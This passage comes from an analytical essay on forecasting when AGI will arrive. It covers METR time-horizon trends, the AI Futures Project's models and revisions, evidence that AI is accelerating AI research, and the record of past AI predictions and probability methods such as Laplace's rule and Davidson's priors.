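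Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that the more recent data suggested a faster pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later in 2026, both Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at about four months. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours.

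The number of doublings needed to get from a 16-hour horizon to a longer one is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A working month is 167 hours, the figure that METR's Megan Kinniment uses in 張 (2025), *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. That is about ten times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings.

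| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

Changing the doubling time alone moves the projected date for tasks that take a person a working year by more than two years. All three doubling times come from the same series of measurements, but they differ because the forecaster has to choose how far back to look. A longer period gives more data, but it includes years in which companies trained their models differently.

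The forecast also depends on its starting point. In July 2025 Kinniment expected the month-long horizon by early 2030 if the seven-month doubling continued. Starting from March 2026, the same method and doubling time give early 2028, because the horizon had doubled faster than every seven months in between.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

The starting value is uncertain. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough. Mythos Preview's horizon may have been well above 16 hours in March, which would make every date in the table earlier. METR also can't currently check an extrapolation beyond 16 hours.

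Success half the time would not be good enough for most jobs. Suppose a project consists of ten 16-hour pieces, each of which must be right before the next can begin, and an AI has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If nobody checks its work and its failures are independent, its chance of finishing the project is one in 1,024. A person who catches the errors would improve those odds a great deal, but then the AI would not be doing the job alone. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, for example, every date would be two doublings later, or eight months at the middle rate.

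METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mostly from software and have results that somebody can score. A system could reach a year-long horizon on such tasks and still do badly at negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward, which the tasks don't measure. Second Thoughts made this point in May 2025, when commentators were citing the trend as proof that AGI would arrive within five years, and added that the study was if anything evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The second claim has held up less well because it relied on the slower trend.

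The largest gap is that there is no settled task length, or horizon, at which an AI would count as AGI. One could argue for a month, because few office tasks run longer without review, or for several years, because some people do sustain a research programme or a building project for that long. Perhaps no finite horizon is right, since a person with enough time can keep making progress on a task of almost any length, and an AI that fully matched people might do the same.

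Some forecasters therefore expect the doubling time to shrink. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year around the end of 2027 instead of mid-2028. It also becomes infinite after 40 months, in July 2029, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. With a constant doubling time, it never does. The measurements so far can't settle which curve is right, and the choice of curve can affect the forecast more than anything METR has measured.

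### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's model starts with effective compute, as Cotra's does, and adds the ways AI changes AI research. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model then follows a loop in which better AI does more of the coding, researchers can run experiments sooner, and the efficiency of AI software improves faster. This raises effective compute, which makes the AI better again. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. In the model, AI improves at this too. Later milestones are the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human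 team without AI, and then an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each forecaster in the group chooses a range for every input. The computer runs the loop many times with values from those ranges, and the share of runs that reach a milestone by a given year is taken as the probability of reaching it by then. The forecasters then adjust the output for whatever they think the model has missed. In August 2026, for instance, the model produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from Brendan Halstead's ranges. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

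The forecast depends on how capable an automated coder has to be. The group originally set that level using METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level they guess an automated coder would bring in. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

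A simple version of the uplift method tracks the amount of uplift above 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

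Changing the target from 20 to 32, the typical value in the full model, delays this date by less than four months. The present uplift affects the date far more. A study by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Both figures are probably biased. METR thought its own was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study, while the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the employees probably overestimate. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today, which should be the easiest input to observe, can therefore shift the date by well over a year.

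### The revisions, and what caused them

The group has revised its dates four times since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group moved them later in late December 2025, when its new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, about three years later than before. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He also said that his own forecast was now "around 2030" and had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Because the group had replaced its model, the delay reflects a change of method as well as slower progress.

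In April 2026 it moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the reasons were new measurements, but Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon that he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, and at four months each that is about six months. By this rough reckoning, something like a third of the change came from a new opinion about the target and not from anything AI systems had done. (The share would be smaller if doublings get faster as they go.)

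The August revision moved the dates only slightly earlier, although much of the model had changed. Kokotajlo became a little more confident when he noticed that his forecasts from time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person had guessed the inputs to all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits it may have unintentionally steered them towards its existing views. It also admits that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift figures.

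The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main cause of the change this time was new evidence from a METR report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

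### Whether faster research compounds

METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In a report published on 5 November, it estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that the company did not achieve this by increasing its training compute more quickly. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI by raising 2 to the power of 0.8.

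Even with the most aggressive set of inputs, their own model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. They then discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate, and in the remaining runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date needs caution, because such a low probability may mean that METR's estimate is mistaken, or that the model is wrong in ways that keeping only the matching runs doesn't repair. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so they don't confirm one another as much as their number suggests.

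AI can speed up research without making it keep accelerating. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes a year, and that the doubled efficiency lets AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each requires two and a half times as much, the second takes fifteen months, and progress slows down despite the help from AI. The dispute over runaway acceleration is about which case is closer to the truth, and one measurement of a faster pace cannot settle it.

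METR gives several reasons to doubt the estimated speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, something other than labour must be limiting progress, since the company is improving its models only twice as fast. The obvious candidate is compute for experiments.

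Outsiders can't examine most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. By his account, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be making rapid progress. METR takes no payment for such work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*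 notes that the companies it evaluates give it access to their models, and that METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings.

Public data point to a steadier pace. In a September 2026 analysis of its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the best score from any company had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both analyses came before METR's November report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that somebody who looks only at released models can reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged trend. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He was not surprised by it, but others were, including Ryan Greenblatt, whose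 estimates the AI Futures group uses and who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Epoch and METR could both be right, since Epoch tracks the best public model from any company and METR tracks one company's internal work. If so, the public trend should steepen as Anthropic releases its newer models. If the trend stays at about 14 points a year through 2027, Naam's doubts will look much more justified.

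### Compute, electricity and pauses

All of these forecasts depend on compute continuing to grow, or on something else replacing that growth. In the figures Alexander takes from Epoch, the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute combines a 3.6-fold increase in compute with a threefold gain in efficiency. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the same growth in effective compute would take a little over twice as long. A time horizon that doubled every four months would then double about every nine months. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work.

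Such growth cannot last very long. Spending meets a limit well before it reaches the size of the economy, which is why Cotra capped it, and data centres need chips, buildings and power stations that take years to construct. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and has no confidence in this conclusion.

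A slowdown that begins in 2028 may make little difference to the date of AGI if AI has taken over most AI research by then. If AI still needs several more years of growth at that point, forecasts of AGI in the late 2020s could be wrong by a decade. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed other forecasts and looked for such limits. They concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

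Companies can also decide to pause training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it paused the training of its latest models in September. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. But METR estimated that Anthropic was still moving at about twice its old pace in October, so short and partial pauses have not obviously changed the trend.

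The AI Futures dates don't account for pauses. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", because it found that its members had earlier made different assumptions about this without noticing. When a legislator hears "2027" from the group, that date assumes nobody slows down, even though the group is urging everyone to do so. The group's model can also give a rough idea of what a pause would achieve. It now simulates training runs separately, because a better algorithm doesn't improve AI systems until someone trains one with it. If only large training runs were banned, researchers could save up improvements for the next run, so the delay could be shorter than the ban.

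## How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics often cite these failures as a reason to ignore present forecasts. But some of the best-known examples look different in their original context, and in recent years forecasters have also greatly overestimated how long it would take before AI could do certain tasks.

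### The founders' predictions

The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as how machines could use language or improve themselves, and they gave no date for general AI. Popular accounts sometimes overstate their aim, treating the workshop as an attempt to build a thinking machine in one summer.

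The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop may have privately hoped for more than they proposed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions back to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, reports that John McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought. In their proposal, they also claimed that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the capacity of computers. In 1961 Marvin Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.

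Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sceptics quote this prediction more than any other. Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

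This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage determines who does which job even when one party is better at all of them. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him. Simon could therefore consistently believe that machines would be capable of all work by 1980 and that people would still have jobs. In context, he wasn't predicting machines that do everything more cheaply than people, which HLMI requires, but his claim about capability was still wrong. He also predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

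The case against Minsky is weaker. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Others in the field thought this somewhat wishful, and many said "give us 15 years". Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and decades later said Darrach had made it up.

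Darrach's article contains other errors. It gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and describes the robot in its title exploring a corridor, although Bert Raphael, who helped to build the robot, recalled that the team had never demonstrated anything to Darrach. But Minsky's account of what he had really believed is hard to confirm. He said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky's own writing is a safer source for a failed prediction. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

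The mathematician I. J. Good gave numerical forecasts and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would bring an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. The forecasts were for slightly different developments, but his expected wait grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970. Good admitted he was uncertain, but his ranges were much too narrow.

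### What other researchers expected

Others at the time were more skeptical. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a report for RAND that the methods of the time would not produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, but admits it is hard to know whether the report would have persuaded him at the time.

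The earliest known survey of experts on the question, from 1972, gives a better idea of opinion in the field. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that, which meant after 2022. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median date would be around 2014, which was too early on most definitions but more than thirty years later than Simon's date. Nothing since then has shown that the largest group was wrong.

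Researchers made few forecasts of human-level AI for most of the 1970s and 1980s, so it is inaccurate to say that they have been promising it in twenty years for seventy years. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published forecasts by individuals found only three from between 1971 and 1992. Companies invested heavily in AI in the early 1980s, but mostly in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers were worried enough about exaggerated hopes that they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom.

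### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a count of past predictions rather than anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, and found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

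Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which somebody gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. If a person gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. These rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant about the same thing.

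The 95 predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. But 34 of them (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the 75 years after each prediction, about 13% would have fallen in that range. Armstrong and Sotala treat the clustering as weak evidence that people prefer dates that far away. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be checked until late in the researcher's career.

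They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the misread column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the 62 predictions with that entry to be the experts' predictions. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks,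 appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was a mistake.

Armstrong then counted again, using groups based on what people actually worked on:

| Group | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

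AGI researchers predicted a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did. They may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was near. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or which group is more accurate. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", and the row for "others" represents fewer than ten predictions. He still sees a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

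The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and made some other corrections, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People with different contacts might have collected quite different forecasts.

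The cleaned data suggest that the earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64, the same as getting six heads in a row. AI Impacts also compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although the difference varied a lot between surveys. People with a striking view are probably more likely to publish it. A committee that hears only from people who volunteer predictions may therefore get earlier dates than a survey would give.

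"Always twenty years away" still describes some forecasts. Respondents to the last large survey of AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 18 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 24 years. The earliest current forecasts, from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, are for less than ten years, soon enough that the people who made them can be held to account if they are wrong.

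By 2012, 15 of the predictions in the original collection had failed, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it a bad sign that the rest looked so similar. But until AGI arrives, a collection like this can only reveal forecasts that were too early. Even if forecasters erred equally in both directions, the only errors visible so far would be dates that came too soon. Forecasts that were too late can be found only among predictions of narrower events that have already happened.

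### Forecasts that were too late

The best-known example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI progress and threats to humanity. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* uses both facts to support the claim that AI keeps surprising experts. The page is on a campaigning website that calls smarter-than-human AI "lethally dangerous".

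A forecaster who gives 2.3% to many events should see about one in 43 of them happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, especially when a critic has picked it out afterwards. Someone who correctly gave 2.3% to each of 40 unrelated events would still have a 60% chance of seeing at least one happen. The result does help to compare forecasters, though. Someone who had given the medal a 20% chance would have assigned almost nine times as much probability to what happened, which is a good reason to take that person more seriously on similar questions.

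The campaigners' page also cites Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI, which moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023. This shift shows that forecasters changed their minds, but their old dates may still turn out to be closer to the truth than their new ones.

Sceptics' mistakes can be exaggerated in retelling, as Minsky's were. The page says that in 1903 the *New York Times* "confidently asserted" that powered flight would take a million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. The original passage, reproduced in a note on the page, reads more like a taunt than a forecast. It gives the time engineers would need if they developed a flying machine the way evolution develops a wing. The page's other example is better, because Wilbur Wright knew far more about the problem than a newspaper did. By the page's account, he despairingly predicted in 1901 that flight would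 take a thousand years.

### *AI 2027* and Shane Legg

The scenario *AI 2027* describes events in enough detail to check them against what happened. When its authors graded the part about 2025, they estimated that real events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later assessment put the figure nearer 75%. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI reaching superintelligence in late 2027. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% to 75% of its original pace, AI would reach superintelligence between late 2028 and mid-2029.

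That calculation assumes that the later part of the scenario will run at the same relative speed as the first. In the scenario, however, AI progresses much faster once it takes over AI research, and a grade for 2025 gives little information about whether that will happen. The authors also graded their own forecast. A proper test would compare their score with that of somebody who had simply extended the trends of early 2025, who might have done about as well. Even so, much of the early part was recognisable, although it was too fast. That is hard to reconcile with Gary Marcus's dismissal of the narrative, reported by The Independent, as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

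In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The forecast is still open, and neither outcome could prove it wrong, but the result will still help to compare it with other forecasts from the time. A hypothetical sceptic might have given 5% in the same year. If AGI arrives by 2028, Legg will have given the outcome ten times the probability that the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome 95% and Legg 50%, a ratio of only 1.9. An arrival would therefore be strong evidence for Legg's judgement, while a failure to arrive would be fairly weak evidence against it. Either way, people would first have to agree on a definition of AGI.

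### What a track record can establish

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. Checking this takes many questions with clear answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel some such questions, including how well AI will do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and what 80% time horizon it will reach by the end of 2026. Forecasters learn from the answers, and the public can see whose forecasts were good.

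AGI has no record of resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. They suggest more tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would help, but a forecaster who is good at predicting the milestones may still be wrong about how they relate to AGI. Many of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. Someone in 1960 could have predicted the exact year a computer would beat the world chess champion and still have been badly wrong to expect general intelligence soon afterwards.

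Armstrong and Sotala note that people are fairly good at estimating how long a project will take when it mainly needs labour and money, but bad at estimating when somebody will have a necessary new idea. This is why mathematicians seldom predict the date of a major proof. Progress on a programming benchmark may depend mostly on labour and money. If progress towards AGI does too, success in forecasting benchmarks should carry over to forecasting AGI to some extent. A good record on benchmarks is much less reassuring if AGI also needs new ideas.

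Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about a vague and distant future keep attracting money and attention because nobody can test them yet. He adds that a technology with no precise purpose can survive disappointment because its promoters can redefine what they promised. This is a fair criticism of executives who announce an "AGI era" without defining it, and equally of a sceptic who says that AGI is at least fifty years away. It applies less to forecasters who publish probabilities by year and grade their own forecasts.

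Past forecasts are a better guide to how confident to be than to when AGI will arrive. In 1959, Good guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5. If he had meant this as an 80% interval, it would run from 13 to 30 years. Someone who knew how often such intervals fail might double the factor to 3, widening the interval to about 7 to 60 years. The median would still be 20 years, but the chance of arrival within 7 years would rise from almost nothing to 10%, as would the chance of a wait longer than 60 years.

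Simon's failed forecast does not show that AGI cannot arrive within ten years. A sceptic who wants to use it to move the median later would need a further argument, for example that today's forecasters are optimistic for the same reasons as Simon's generation. Someone who wants to move the median earlier because of the Olympiad medal would likewise have to show that contest mathematics is a better guide to general intelligence than chess was.

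## Whether a probability can be given at all

Some critics argue that any probability for the arrival of AGI is a guess, because there are no past cases to count, and that governments should not act on it. Defenders of such estimates answer that a government acts on some view of the timing in any case, so it should state that view openly.

### Reference classes and Laplace's rule

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes the base rate for a new event. A 19-year-old with a small car in a quiet town belongs to the classes of teenage drivers, small-car drivers and local drivers, and each class has its own accident rate. The facts don't determine which class is the right one. This is the reference-class problem, and it is much worse for predicting AGI than for predicting car accidents.

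One way to estimate the probability of AGI without comparing it with other technologies is to use only the number of years people have tried to build it without success. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the outset. Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

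For AGI, the unbroken run consists of failures. After n years without success, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of failing the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. The product of these fractions over m years is the chance of failing in all of them, and it simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

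If the attempt to build AGI began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it had failed for 70 years by 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. One could also argue that the serious attempt began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field changed its methods. That leaves 14 years of failure and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. Counting from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols, gives less than 3%. These estimates apply the same rule to the same history and differ only in the start date, which historical evidence can't settle.

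### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, traces this sensitivity to a deeper fault in Laplace's rule, which gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of effort and a 91% chance in the first ten. These probabilities are far more optimistic than Herbert Simon's forecasts, and every later estimate depends on how many years of failure have lowered them. The early probabilities also change with the unit of time. The chance for the first decade is 99% with one-month steps and 83% with two-year steps.

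Davidson keeps the method but deliberately chooses its inputs: the start date, the unit that counts as one attempt, the chance of success on the first attempt, and how quickly failures lower the chance for later attempts. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report, describes the model as a series of yearly attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success.

With Davidson's preferred setting for the speed, a chance of 1 in N for the first year falls to 1 in (N + n) after n years of failure. The chance of success within m years becomes m/(N + n + m − 1), and Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Applied to the ten years from 2026, the formula gives these results:

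| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If someone thought from the start that AGI would be very hard, decades of failure barely change their estimate, so the start date hardly matters. The estimate then depends heavily on the chance of success assigned to the first year of research, which Davidson sets by returning to reference classes. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the goals that were never reached and so are missing from this sample, he takes this to imply a first-year chance of perhaps 1 in 300. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that the chance should be below 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical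 conjectures are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

He considers the conjectures the best data but also the least like AGI. The scientific goals are the most relevant, but they depend on someone's choice of which goals to include. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The reference-class problem remains, but it affects the result less. Within that range, the table's answers run from about 1% to 8%, whereas Laplace's rule gave 12% or 40% depending only on the start date.

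The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. Counting effort in calendar years, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's 2021 calculation gave AGI a 4% chance by 2036. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in researchers' working years instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. These estimates were higher because both quantities were growing so fast that the next few years would contain unusually many attempts. He combined the versions, put 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

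By design, these figures leave out most of what people now argue about. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. In 2026, that person would not know that ChatGPT existed. The 8% is a prior, a starting point to be revised using other evidence.

Suppose the progress since 2021 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Prior odds of 8 to 92 then become 80 to 92, and the probability rises from 8% to 47%. If the progress is only three times as likely, the probability rises to 21%. Two people can accept the same prior and still reach very different probabilities, because there is no set of past cases from which to estimate how many times as likely the progress is.

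A forum commenter on the guide *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* accepted part of the model as reasonable but rejected the first-trial probability. The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so it can't have a sensible probability, and called this part of the method "useless". Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take, and need not be literally real. This explains what the first-trial probability means, but doesn't make its value easier to choose.

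His most useful result is probably that, in his model, the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. Anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 had to believe, before the research began, that it would probably take centuries or longer.

### The case against numbers

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate or count the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette and fire insurance involve risk. A forecast of AGI looks much more like uncertainty. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on how people reason with poor information, calls a forecast "Knightian" if the event has no historical analogue and "no defensible base rate". One of its examples is the question of which two powers will be the first to sign a binding treaty on AI safety by the end of 2032. The possible answers are "no treaty"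 and six pairs of powers, such as the United States and China.

The treaty question shows why ignorance alone does not produce a probability. A person with no idea might treat the seven answers as equally likely, which gives "no treaty" a chance of one in seven, or 14%. Merging the six pairs into a single answer, "some treaty", would raise that chance to 50%, even though the person knows no more than before.

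Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, applied this kind of doubt to government policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to the public, and that it can't do so with an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction if reasonable people are free to reject that estimate. They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, and argue that all three fail.

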